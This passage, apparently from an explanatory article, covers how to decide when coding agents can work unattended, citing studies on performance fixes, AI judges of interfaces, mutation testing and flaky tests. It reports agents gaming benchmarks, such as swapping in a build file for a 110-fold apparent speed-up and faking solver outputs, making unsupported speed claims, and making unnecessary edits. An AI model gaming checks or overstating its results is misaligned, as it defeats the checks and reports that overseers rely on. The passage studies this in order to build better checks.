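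Maintainers seem to have paid little attention to the evidence. They merged 51% of the fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that didn't change the tests, a difference that could be due to chance. A project's history with agents predicted acceptance much better. Projects that had merged no more than 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Projects that had never received a pull request from the agent in question accepted 37%, while those that had merged at least 20 from it accepted 70%.

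A good record might be a sensible reason to trust an agent, but some of this pattern is habit. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person who started the agent usually merges its work. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js, for instance, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store some results so that zooming wouldn't recalculate them, but it never saved them for decoded audio, so the program still recalculated them every time. The low merge rate reported earlier for performance work is therefore poor evidence of how many of the speed-ups are real.

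### The evidence agents offer

Agents now report measurements about as often as people do. In pull requests from before August 2025, however, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of a performance gain in 45.7% of those written by agents and 63.6% of those written by people (*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*). One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up without including any code to measure it.

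*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with data up to June 2026. It compares 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, matched by week. Over the whole period, 82% of the agents' pull requests and 81% of the human ones offered some evidence. Benchmarks were the main evidence in 46.1% of the agents' cases and 57.2% of the human ones. Agents relied more on reasoning about the code, for example by arguing that a new method needs fewer steps.

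The difference in benchmark use had disappeared by the end of the period:

| Main evidence is a benchmark | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 31.6% | 49.4% |
| April to June 2026 | 60.1% | 58.7% |

This shows that agents now present their work much as people do, but not necessarily that they measure it properly. Peng and colleagues read the pull requests without running the code, and they point out that an agent could have learned to imitate a benchmark report. The human standard is also low, since only about half of the pull requests with evidence, whether by agents or people, contained a performance figure that the researchers' software could find.

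Among changes that added caching or buffering and came with a benchmark or profile, 96 reported a gain in speed or data traffic, but only 17 of those also reported an increase in memory use. Some of the others may have used hardly any extra memory, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the pull request. A team that cares about memory use has to put a limit on it in the check, because neither agents nor people reliably report increases.

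### When the measurement comes with the task

Agents do well when somebody has already worked out what to measure. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 agents, most of them built on models from 2026, to speed up 32 scientific programs. Each task specifies the data, the required outputs, which parts of the run are timed, and what the agent may change. The agent has eight hours and can run a public test as often as it likes. A separate program then checks and times the final version on inputs the agent hasn't seen, which are often larger.

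Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, reached that speed on all 32 tasks. When Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified programs the same way, they measured between 0.923 and 1.017 times the original speed, so chance alone would hardly ever have produced a speed-up of 1.25.

The researchers also tested the check by submitting 14 prepared programs for two of the tasks. Eight had deliberate faults, such as a missing output. The check rejected all eight and accepted every valid program. A company could test its own performance check the same way before giving an agent the task, and it would need only a few deliberately slow or broken versions.

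Even a careful speed measurement holds only for the settings used. Liu and colleagues ran one program's unchanged source code under four combinations of build and runtime settings, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. The fastest run used four threads (parallel lines of work). With the same build settings but only one thread, the program ran at 0.71 times the original speed. An agent that tunes a program on a test machine may therefore make it slower for customers with different computers.

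These results are much better than those from real pull requests, but the comparison doesn't show how much the supplied measurement contributed. The agents were newer, and the tasks came from supercomputing competitions, where there was plenty of room for improvement. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by using GPT-5.1 in both an ordinary agent and one that received a summary of where each program spent its time. After every attempt, the second agent also received the measured speed-up or any test failures and had to continue. It matched the human expert's speed-up on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary agent, and on 74% of a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, compared with 26%. The two agents also differed in their underlying software, so the feedback may not account for the whole gain.

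In 2025, agents solved fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks. PerfAgent has since solved many times that share with a model that is now old, but people still cite the earlier figure as evidence that agents are bad at performance work.

### Fast for the wrong reasons

A large measured speed-up can be a sign that an agent has gamed the benchmark. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven combinations of models and agent software 12 deliberately slow programs to speed up. Some of the first speed-ups were far too large for normal optimisation to explain. The researchers read the records of those runs and found that agents had studied how the benchmark tested the program and written code to suit it. One run appeared 110 times faster because the agent had substituted a file produced during the build, and the researchers threw that result out.

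In other cases they banned the shortcut and ran the task again. Two agents had produced the expected answers to a set of equations without properly solving them. On the second attempt, Codex with GPT-5.5 legitimately made the program 13 times faster, while OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 made it no faster. A developer couldn't have known from the first measurements which of the two could do the work.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as a shortcut. A company that only processes one kind of file may be happy with a program that is fast on that kind and slow on others. Cui and colleagues therefore judged each case individually, with one expert making the final decision, and don't report a rate of cheating. In everyday work, the developer can avoid most of the ambiguity by telling the agent which inputs the speed-up has to cover, then timing the result on new examples of those inputs.

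The choice of inputs matters even when the agent takes no shortcut. Qi and colleagues ran a rejected fix to VibeTunnel, a terminal program, that was supposed to reduce how many updates it sent to the screen. With short bursts of activity, which the agent had used as its example, the number fell by 75%, as promised. With steady activity, the on-screen animation froze for four seconds. A check that only counted updates would have passed the change, even though an existing test of the program's output failed and anyone watching the screen would have seen the problem immediately.

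## Can appearance, usability and taste be checked by machine?

Many interface faults, like VibeTunnel's frozen animation, are obvious to a person but easy for a script to miss, so by the rule of thumb, interface work should be left to people. But most requests to change an interface include parts that a script can check, and researchers are building AI judges for the rest.

### Splitting up a settings page

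Suppose the invoicing company asks an agent to redesign the program's settings page, because customers can't find the option for choosing between day-first and month-first dates. A developer can turn much of this request into checks:

| Requirement | How a script can check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The settings work | Choose month-first dates, save, reload the page and open an invoice due on 3 April | Whether customers understand the option |
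| No setting has disappeared | Compare the list of options with the old page's list | Whether the options are in sensible groups |
| The text fits | Measure every label at phone and desktop widths | Whether the labels are well worded |
| The text is readable | Calculate the contrast between text and background | Whether the colours go together |
| The page follows the approved design | Compare a screenshot with the designer's image | Whether the design was any good |

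Contrast is easy to check because a standard already exists. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which cover how to make websites usable for people with disabilities, define it as

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Text of ordinary size needs a contrast of at least 4.5. On a white background, the grey with the colour code #767676 has a contrast of 4.54 and passes. The grey #777777 has 4.48 and fails, though hardly anyone could tell the two apart. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, but an agent can meet it without asking anyone.

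A person can also turn a matter of taste into something a script can measure by deciding in advance what would look better. In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a website with five staggered blocks and asked for two neat rows no more than 1,400 pixels high. Gemini 3 Pro's version was 1,613 pixels high and hid the blocks' numbers behind pictures, so it failed.

The company could also time how long ten customers take to find the date option. That would be an objective test of the layout, but it requires ten people, so an agent working alone can't run it after every change.

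### Comparing screenshots

The simplest automatic check of a page's appearance is to compare a screenshot with a reference image and reject the page if too many pixels differ. This catches accidental changes well. If the agent was supposed to alter only the settings page, for example, all the other pages should look the same as before.

It is hard to choose a good tolerance, though. A screenshot of 1,440 by 900 pixels has about 1.3 million pixels, so a limit of 1% allows nearly 13,000 of them to change. A Save button of 120 by 40 pixels covers only 4,800, so it could vanish without failing the check. But an extra line of text at the top could push everything down and cause a correct page to fail.

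Comparing the parts of a page separately avoids some of these errors. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DOne*, measure how well the blocks, text, colours and positions each match the original. Their text score depends on how many characters the two versions share:

text match = 2 × shared characters / total characters in both versions

This score can also mislead. Suppose an option should read "Do not share my data" and the agent leaves out "not". The two versions have 20 and 16 characters and share 16, so the score is 32/36, or 0.89, although the option now means the opposite. For wording that matters, a team should require an exact match.

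A redesign also needs a new reference image, because the page is meant to look different. If a designer draws it, a person has already made the decisions about taste and the agent only has to reproduce them. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead used an image generator to draw references for slides, posters and dashboards. These images helped models produce better-looking work, but image generators often garble text and numbers. A strict comparison with such an image would reward an agent for copying the mistakes and penalise it for a different layout that works just as well.

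### Scoring a page against a rubric

Without a reference image, a model can score the page against a rubric, a written list of what a good result should have. The Qwen team tested this in *The Verification Horizon* on 671 web development tasks, each done by eight models. They turned each task into a rubric of about 26 items. About 38% of the items were about function and 19% about content, and most of the others covered visual design, layout and user experience. An AI judge read the page's code, looked at screenshots and scored each item from 0 to 10.

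The judge ranked the eight models much as people did. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 with one judge model and 0.91 with another. A second measure, Kendall's tau, implies that the judge models put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

The judges did much worse on single comparisons (the paper calls them "battles"), each presumably between two models' pages for the same task. They agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of the 15,698 comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, tossing a coin would give 50%. Judges that usually picked the wrong winner could hardly have ranked the models so well, so ties must have lowered the figure.

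The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, which could have lowered the judge's agreement rate. In another study, Dou and colleagues had professional annotators compare 160 pairs of finished websites, and the annotators called 34% of them ties. If the Qwen team's annotators called ties as often, and the judge, which combines scores for 26 items, never scored two pages exactly equally, the judge could have agreed with them on at most 66% of comparisons. Its agreement rate of 34% to 41% would then mean that it picked the annotators' winner in 52% to 62% of the comparisons that had one, which is still not much better than tossing a coin.

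A judge can be this unreliable on single pages and still rank models well, because its errors cancel out over many tasks. If one model always makes the better page and a judge recognises the better page only 55% of the time, the judge has a more than 99% chance of preferring that model overall across 671 tasks, provided its errors are independent. This averaging helps a company choose between models, but not a developer who needs one settings page, so agreement on single comparisons is the better guide to delegating one task. A judge that ranks models well may still do worse on that measure, since the judge model that ranked the eight models better agreed with people less often on single comparisons.

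A team that wants a pass-or-fail result also has to choose a pass mark. When the Qwen team gave the judge stricter instructions, the scores fell but the models' ranking stayed the same. So a pass mark of 7 out of 10 means little until someone has checked how the judge scores pages that people have already accepted or rejected.

More specific questions may help. Gao and colleagues wrote roughly 36 yes-or-no questions for each task, and revised their method of writing them until the checklists agreed with people's rankings of paired results more than 90% of the time. They made these revisions using 50 set-aside examples, so some of the agreement comes from tuning, but they also report strong agreement on the finished benchmark. The checklists included questions about style, which a design passed only if it could go into production without further visual changes. All the models, including GPT-5.5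 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored below 60% on the style questions.

### Judging from a picture alone

General-purpose models judge designs poorly when they see only screenshots and have no checklist. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 pairs of designs with known winners from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and counts how many take the intended action, such as signing up. The models had to pick the winner from the screenshots.

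GPT-5 was right 90% of the time when the winning image was shown second but 34% when it was shown first, so it mostly chose the second image. It picked the winner in both orders for 31% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 26%. Random guessing would give 25%. PerceptUI, a model trained on people's recorded answers and their explanations for those answers, reached 44%.

An A/B test measures what users do, which isn't quite the same as what they like. But the untrained models were also close to chance when asked which of two designs was of higher quality. GPT-5 was right 55% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 54%, compared with 79% for PerceptUI.

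People also differ in their tastes, so no judge can agree with everyone. In another test, the models predicted how individual participants had rated a website's looks from 1 to 9. GPT-5.5 gave the exact rating 29% of the time, but was off by 1.2 points on average. PerceptUI, which received a profile of each participant, was exactly right 44% of the time.

Newer models may be better at this. A team can easily test its judge for the most basic fault by showing it the same two designs in both orders. If the judge picks a different design when the order changes, its verdict is no help in choosing between them.

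### Operating the page

A screenshot of the new settings page can't show whether the Save button works. The Qwen team therefore built an interactive judge, which tests a page in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and the page's structure, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen.
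3. Another model scores images from the recording, together with the code, against the rubric.

The interactive judge was better than the other judges for training. When the Qwen team rewarded a model using judges given only code and still images, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores more than it improved the pages. With the interactive judge, the code's length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. In a separate experiment, another model made four versions of each page and then trained on those the interactive judge selected. Its score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

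The interactive judge plans every action before the first click, so it can't investigate an unexpected message. Its scores also depend on which buttons it happens to press. Showing it the checklist before it planned its actions raised the ratings of both models examined by about 15 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Repeated evaluations of the same pages changed a model's rating by up to 30 points, while the two models were only about 40 points apart. Each rating covers 300 tasks, so verdicts on single pages probably vary much more. The paper doesn't report how often the interactive judge agrees with people about a single page.

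The websites in Dou and colleagues' study show why a judge needs to operate the page. The annotators who compared the 160 pairs worked from screenshots, and their comments show that disagreements centred on interaction, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly. In one task, 13 models modified the same school website. Their final pages looked nearly identical but met anywhere from one to all five of the requirements.

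A person who only glances at a page can miss the same faults. Another task included a price calculator for a mailing service. The one built by Dou and colleagues' own model was correct for four of the five quantities tested, but for 499 postcards it showed "$344.30.9999999992724" instead of $344.31. A reviewer would have noticed the error only by entering that quantity, which was on the judge's checklist.

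Dou and colleagues also ran their judge three times on each of 77 finished applications. It gave 90% of the 999 checklist items the same grade every time, but the grade changed on the other 100 or so, which is more than one per application on average. Even the consistent grades may be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same mistake three times. If a single item can decide whether a change passes, a team should run the judge several times and have a person look at any item whose grade changes.

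### Unusable or merely ugly

AI judges are more reliable when they only have to decide whether a result is usable at all. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 129 tasks from real requests to coding agents and graded the results from 0 to 2 on 11 aspects. Their judge agreed with the human reference grades 93.0% of the time on whether a grade should be zero or higher, compared with 92.9% for human annotators. On the stricter test of giving the exact grade, the judge matched people on only some aspects, such as the architecture of the code.

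A judge that is right 93% of the time can still accept most of the unusable results if few results are unusable. Suppose 10 out of 100 results are unusable and the judge is wrong about seven. If all seven errors are unusable results that it accepted, it has caught only three of the ten. A team that relies on such a judge needs to know what share of the unusable results the judge catches.

The judge's comments can also help an agent repair its work. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, an agent built the server side of a workflow tool but left a placeholder instead of screens. Tests of the individual parts could have passed even though nobody could have used the tool. After the feedback, the agent added pages, forms and navigation, and a check in a browser showed that they worked.

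User-experience scores rose by 6 to 23 percentage points across the 19 combinations of model and agent software. The same judge scored the work before and after revision, so part of the gain may come from agents doing what this judge scores highly. Revision also made 9 to 34 of each combination's 129 results worse. An unattended agent should therefore replace its first version only if the revision scores better and still passes the ordinary tests.

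### What to leave to a person

Only a small part of most interface tasks is "judged by taste". For the settings page, scripts can check the functions, the contrast and the fit of the text, and a judge that operates the page can catch many unusable versions. AI judges are still too unreliable to have the final say on whether a single working page is clear and pleasant. The Qwen team lists natural animation, a comfortable visual hierarchy and overall polish among the qualities that current judges struggle to assess. An agent can still do all of the work unattended and leave only the judgment of taste to a person at the end.

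Having someone look at a single page usually takes less time than building an automated judge. Looking at the settings page on a phone and a desktop computer might take five minutes. Writing a rubric and comparing the judge's verdicts with people's could easily take eight hours, so the judge would save time only after about 96 pages. A company that produces hundreds of similar pages may find this worthwhile. Scripts that check contrast and text fit save time much sooner, because they work on any page and nobody has to tune them to people's tastes.

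People can often explain what is wrong once they see the result. The Qwen team had a model label about 536,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, the engineers objected to the assistant's work in 20% of their messages, and the model labeled 82% of those objections unambiguous. One engineer wrote, "Revert to the previous colors". The engineers expressed approval in only 3.5% of the messages and gave no verdict in the rest, so a developer who needs a decision about a page should ask for a clear yes or no.

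The reviewer should look at the page after the automatic checks have run. The Qwen team noticed that people without a rubric tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly. If the checks have already rejected the broken versions, the reviewer can concentrate on how the page looks and feels. The agent could also prepare two or three working versions, since choosing between designs is often easier than describing the right one in advance.

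Some pages don't need even that. If only three colleagues use a settings page and the developer can restore the old version in a minute, the company can publish the new one and wait for complaints.

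## How should someone decide whether to leave an agent alone with a task?

A mistake on a settings page for three colleagues does little harm, but one on the login page could expose customers' accounts, however good the tests are. A developer therefore needs to know how reliable the check is and how much harm a false pass would do. Six questions, asked in this order, cover both:

1. Does a check exist, and does it fail now for the right reason?
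2. Would it fail on a plausible wrong solution?
3. Does it test at the level of the change?
4. Does it give the same result on every run?
5. Can the agent alter it?
6. What would a false pass cost, and can anyone undo the change?

The answers to the first five questions show how far the developer can trust a passing check. If one of those answers is bad, the developer can often repair the check before the agent starts. The answer to the last question determines whether the team can merge the work without reading it. If a mistake would do almost no harm, the developer can skip to the last question.

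### A failure for the right reason

For a bug fix, the developer runs the reproduction test on the current code and reads the error message. The test for the invoice dated 31/12/2025 should fail because the program can't read the date. If it fails because the test machine lacks a library, the failure isn't evidence that the test detects the bug, and the test may pass as soon as someone installs the library.

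If the test already passes, either it misses the bug or someone has fixed the bug. An agent may change the code anyway. For *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each and asked agents built on five models to resolve the issue. The right response was to change nothing except perhaps tests and documentation. The agents changed the code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases.

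The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one rightly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

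Under either of the last two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected about 80% of the time that the bug was gone. It often still edited the code unless the instructions allowed it to do nothing.

Allowing agents to report that a bug was gone also led them to leave more bugs unfixed. In 150 other tasks, the code already contained a wrong fix, so the agent still had work to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 71% of these tasks when it received only the issue, and in 81% when it was also allowed to report that the bug was gone. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77% to 94%.

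Adding a correct test for the fixed bug to the project helped only a little. With that test in place and only the issue to go on, the two models left the code unchanged in 73% and 70% of cases. It is safer for a script to run the test first and start the agent only if the test fails. Newer models may show better judgement, but this precaution takes almost no effort.

Some changes, such as tidying code or upgrading a library, are supposed to preserve behaviour, so no test should fail at the start. For these changes, the developer has to find out whether the existing tests would detect a mistake.

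### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect mistakes. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The tests catch the mutant if at least one of them fails, and otherwise miss it.

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that behave differently from the original

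*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) names two packages for mutation testing, mutmut and cosmic-ray, and warns that some mutants (altered versions of the code) still give the expected results. For example, changing "day is at most 12" to "day is less than 13" makes no difference if days are whole numbers. Someone has to recognise such mutants and leave them out of the score.

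*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder version to judge tests written by agents. It runs the tests on the working program, replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing, and runs the tests again. The tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

One task was to write tests for the function that applies a user's rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document-management program. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with messages the program had already seen, which it should leave alone, so a stub that just returned zero also passed. The reference solution tested cases where the function has to act, such as a deletion that shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one. Raghavendra and colleagues often saw agents write tests that ran the right code but checked too little. The best agent succeeded on only 44% of the 90 test-writing tasks, which also required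 the tests to cover everything on an expert's list.

Mutation testing needs working code, which a developer with an unfixed bug doesn't have yet. They can instead write two or three plausible wrong fixes, or ask another agent to, and confirm that the test rejects each one. For the invoicing bug, the month-first fix described earlier would be one of these. *SWE-ABS* used wrong fixes this way on SWE-bench Verified and also added tests for code that the original tests had not run. It strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing solutions from 30 leading agents.

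Tests with a high mutation score can still miss an agent's mistakes, because mutants don't necessarily resemble them. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, the tests caught 550 of 567 mutants. The researchers had used those same mutants to find and repair weak tests, so they expect the tests to catch a smaller share of new bugs.

### Matching the test to the change

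A test can be strict and still look at too small a part of the program. The V-Model, a scheme from systems engineering, pairs each level of design with a kind of test. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, used its four pairs to classify the evidence in pull requests:

| What changes | Matching test | Example for the invoicing program | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Acceptance test | A customer can import day-first invoices | 4% |
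| System design | System test | An imported invoice appears on the right monthly statement | 32% |
| Architecture (how parts connect) | Integration test | The import screen passes the date to the reminder service unchanged | 60% |
| Module (one piece of code) | Unit test | The date function reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April | 44% |

The last column shows how often VeeReview's automatic judgements matched labels that people had agreed on for 25 pull requests. A rule based on the changed files decides the unit-test pair, and a language model decides the other three. All four pairs fell well short of the 80% target that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance.

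The program may not be the only source of error, because the two people who labelled the pull requests hardly agreed with each other before they settled on common labels. Their agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But about a quarter of the program's verdicts changed between identical runs. The four pairs are useful as questions for a developer to think through, but a program like this can't yet answer them reliably.

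In GameEngineBench, 42% of the solutions that passed every smaller test (209 of 493) failed at least one end-to-end test, which runs the whole program. The failure rate was 26% on tasks whose smaller tests included integration tests and 63% on the other tasks. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that integration tests catch many of the faults that unit tests miss.

Tests at any level can also miss unfinished restructuring. When Raghavendra and colleagues judged agents' restructuring by tests alone, every model passed 60% to 80% of the time. Pass rates were 15 to 40 percentage points lower when they judged the work by an expert's list of required improvements. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a new function but kept the old one it had been told to remove. A script that searches for the old name would have caught that.

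### Results that change from run to run

Flaky tests can lead an agent to change correct code. They are a bigger problem in a large test suite, because even rare failures add up. If each of 3,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about 26% of full runs will have at least one failure.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* covers 1,960 Java projects from September 2023 to August 2024. Developers reran 52,610 builds (automatic CI runs), not counting reruns caused by GitHub's approval step. In 68% of these builds, at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. About half of the projects had at least one such build. The most common causes of these mixed results were flaky tests, network problems and trouble obtaining libraries.

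A single rerun often isn't enough to expose a flaky test. In 29% of the flaky builds, the result changed only after two or more reruns, and in extreme cases it took 20. A test that fails at random 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and it takes about 60 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Running a test 60 times is practical for one new test that takes a second, but not for a whole CI run. For existing tests, a team can look through its CI history for tests that have both passed and failed on the same code.

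Agents may also add flaky tests of their own. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) scanned test files from the AIDev dataset for common causes of flakiness, such as reading files, waiting for a fixed time or using random numbers. They found an average of 0.41 warning signs per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. These signs don't prove that a test is flaky, because many tests read files without trouble. But if the agent's work includes new tests, a script should run them repeatedly before the team relies on them.

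When a test fails during the task, the agent should run it on the original code as well. If it fails there too, the agent's change probably isn't the cause.

### Deciding what the agent may edit

A team can keep its tests out of the agent's reach with the defences against gaming described earlier. It also has to decide which files to protect for each task. An agent that fixes the date function may need to add a test, but it shouldn't need to change the CI settings.

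In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a second agent listed which files were editable, for inspection only, required or protected before the coding agent began each task. With this list, the number of fully acceptable changes on 40 tasks in a company's software rose from 9 to 18, and the number of unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22. Part of the gain may have come from the list showing the coding agent where to look, and the agent tried each task only once with the list and once without. Nothing forced the agent to obey the list, so such a list doesn't replace the defences against gaming.

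### The cost of a false pass

Reviewing a green change is worthwhile if

chance that it is wrong × share of wrong changes the reviewer catches × cost of a false pass > cost of the review

The chance that a change that passes the check is wrong depends on both the check and the agent, as in the earlier formula. Suppose this chance is 5% and a reviewer catches half of the wrong changes. If a mistake would take an hour to fix, a review saves 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the review itself takes. The average saving rises to 2.5 hours if the fix would take 100 hours. Nobody knows these figures exactly, but the time needed to fix a mistake varies so much between tasks that a rough estimate is usually enough.

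A developer can judge whether a change is reversible by asking what effects would remain after restoring the old code. Restoring it would fix a misplaced button, but payment reminders already sent to the wrong customers would stay in their inboxes.

A false pass also does more harm if the agent builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 requests and never told them whether their earlier work was right. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but finished only 51% of the series with every hidden test passing. Much of this drop comes from repetition, since a 95% chance of success on each request leaves only a 36% chance of completing 20 without a failure. But the mistakes also made later work harder. After a failed request, the agents failed the next one 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started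 it from the developers' own code.

Agents rarely find such mistakes themselves. In a similar experiment, *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend the same feature in a series of stages. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

The agents finished 59% of the series instead of 51% when Cuadron and Gupta told them after each failure only that verification had failed and let them attempt one repair. Someone planning a series of dependent tasks should therefore try out each result before starting the next, even if they would merge a single change without reading it.

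Another AI model may be a poor substitute for that person. Cuadron and Gupta had the ten models review equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and their verdicts were correct only 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### Building the missing check first

If no good check exists, the developer can build one before the agent starts. This is worth the effort if the team will use the check again or if a false pass would cause serious problems. For example, if a test takes two hours to write and saves 15 minutes of review per change, the team recovers the time after eight changes. Building a check usually isn't worthwhile for a one-off change that someone can read in a minute.

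Agents can write the check too, but it's risky for the same agent to write both the check and the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that if an agent misunderstands the request, for example by assuming that the company writes the month first in dates, its code and tests can contain the same mistake, and the tests will still pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested five models on short programming exercises. Tests that a model wrote after faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests that it wrote in a new conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests as it programs. Most of the agent's failures were also programs that passed its own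 tests but failed the project's.

A separate session should therefore write the check first, seeing the request but not the code or the other agent's reasoning. Two sessions with the same model may still misread the request in the same way, so a person should confirm the expected results. For the invoicing bug, that person has to read one line and know that 03/04/2025 means 3 April. An old invoice with a known due date would be even better, because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the request.

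### Six tasks

Here is how six tasks for the invoicing company come out:

| Task | Weakness of the check | Cost of a false pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency upgrade | Tests may not use the library | Usually low | Unattended, and merge unread if the tests use the library |
| Crash with no reproduction | No check yet | The crash continues or the fix hides it | Unattended search for a reproduction, then an unattended fix |
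| Slow endpoint | No target time | Moderate | Build the check, then unattended |
| Settings-page redesign | Can't judge clarity | Low | Unattended, then a short look |
| Documentation correction | No check | Almost none | Unattended, then a glance |
| Login change with full tests | No known weakness | High, perhaps permanent | Unattended, then expert review |

Suppose a company's program needs a newer version of the library that produces its PDF invoices. All the tests pass before the upgrade, so the developer checks whether they depend on the library by replacing its main function with a stub and running them again. If they all still pass, passing them after the upgrade would be almost no evidence that it worked. The upgrade affects the connection between the program and the library, so the most useful test creates a real invoice and compares its text and amounts with those from the old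 version. If a download fails, CI should rerun before the agent tries to repair anything. The agent may edit the list of libraries but not the tests. If the upgrade causes trouble, the company can usually go back to the old version. But an upgrade that converts stored data needs a review, because the old version may not be able to read the converted records.

**Crash with no reproduction.** A customer reports that the program "crashed while exporting", without further details. There is no check yet, so the developer first asks the agent to write a test that causes the crash, or to report that it couldn't. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a failing test only after a review confirms that the failure matches the issue. The developer can do the same by comparing the error with the customer's log. If they match, the task becomes an ordinary bug fix, and the remaining five questions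 apply to the new test. If the agent finds nothing, the report should stay open, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often leave faulty code alone. The developer shouldn't merge a fix based on a guess at the cause, because it might stop the crash by exporting an incomplete file.

**Slow endpoint.** An endpoint is an address where a program answers requests, such as one that lists a customer's invoices. The developer sets a target of 300 milliseconds for a customer with 5,000 invoices, builds a timing check like the one described earlier and confirms that the old code fails it. The check times the whole request, because speeding up one function may not shorten the customer's wait. The agent can't change the target or the test data. CI can rerun the check after every later change, which justifies the hour or two it takes to build. Someone should still read the change if the agent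 stores results for reuse, because a stored list could reach the wrong customer, and a test with only one customer wouldn't catch that.

For the settings-page redesign, the most important script listed earlier is the one that changes the date option and opens an invoice, because a test of the menu alone would pass a page that saves nothing. The agent can do all the work and run the scripts, and a person can then judge whether the page is clear. If customers dislike it, the company can restore the old page.

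Suppose a manual tells customers to enter the month first when they should enter the day first. No test could properly judge the new sentence, so a rule of giving agents only tasks with automatic checks would leave this correction to a person. However, the developer can read the sentence in ten seconds, and a mistake would only confuse a few readers until someone corrected it. A script can reject the change if it touches anything except the manual, which prevents most of the ways it could do real damage. But a wrong command in the instructions for restoring a backup could destroy data, so a person should try such a command on a spare machine.

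A company wants customers' logins to expire after 30 minutes without activity. A new test logs in, moves a simulated clock forward by 31 minutes and requests an invoice. It fails today because the program still shows the invoice. The tests also fail on several deliberately wrong versions, including one that hides the invoice but leaves the login active. They cover the whole path from the login page to the invoice and give the same result in 100 runs, and the agent can't edit them.

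An agent can write this change alone, but someone who knows the login system should read it before the merge, even though, by the simple rule, the task is ideal to leave to an agent and merge unread. If the tests miss a case, a stranger could use someone else's login, and restoring the old code wouldn't take back what the stranger had already seen. If a break-in would take the company 1,000 hours of work to deal with, even a 1% chance that the change is wrong justifies up to five hours of review by someone who would catch half of the mistakes. The reviewer should look especially for things that must never happen, such as an expired login that starts working again, because Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents rarely test for what a program should not do.
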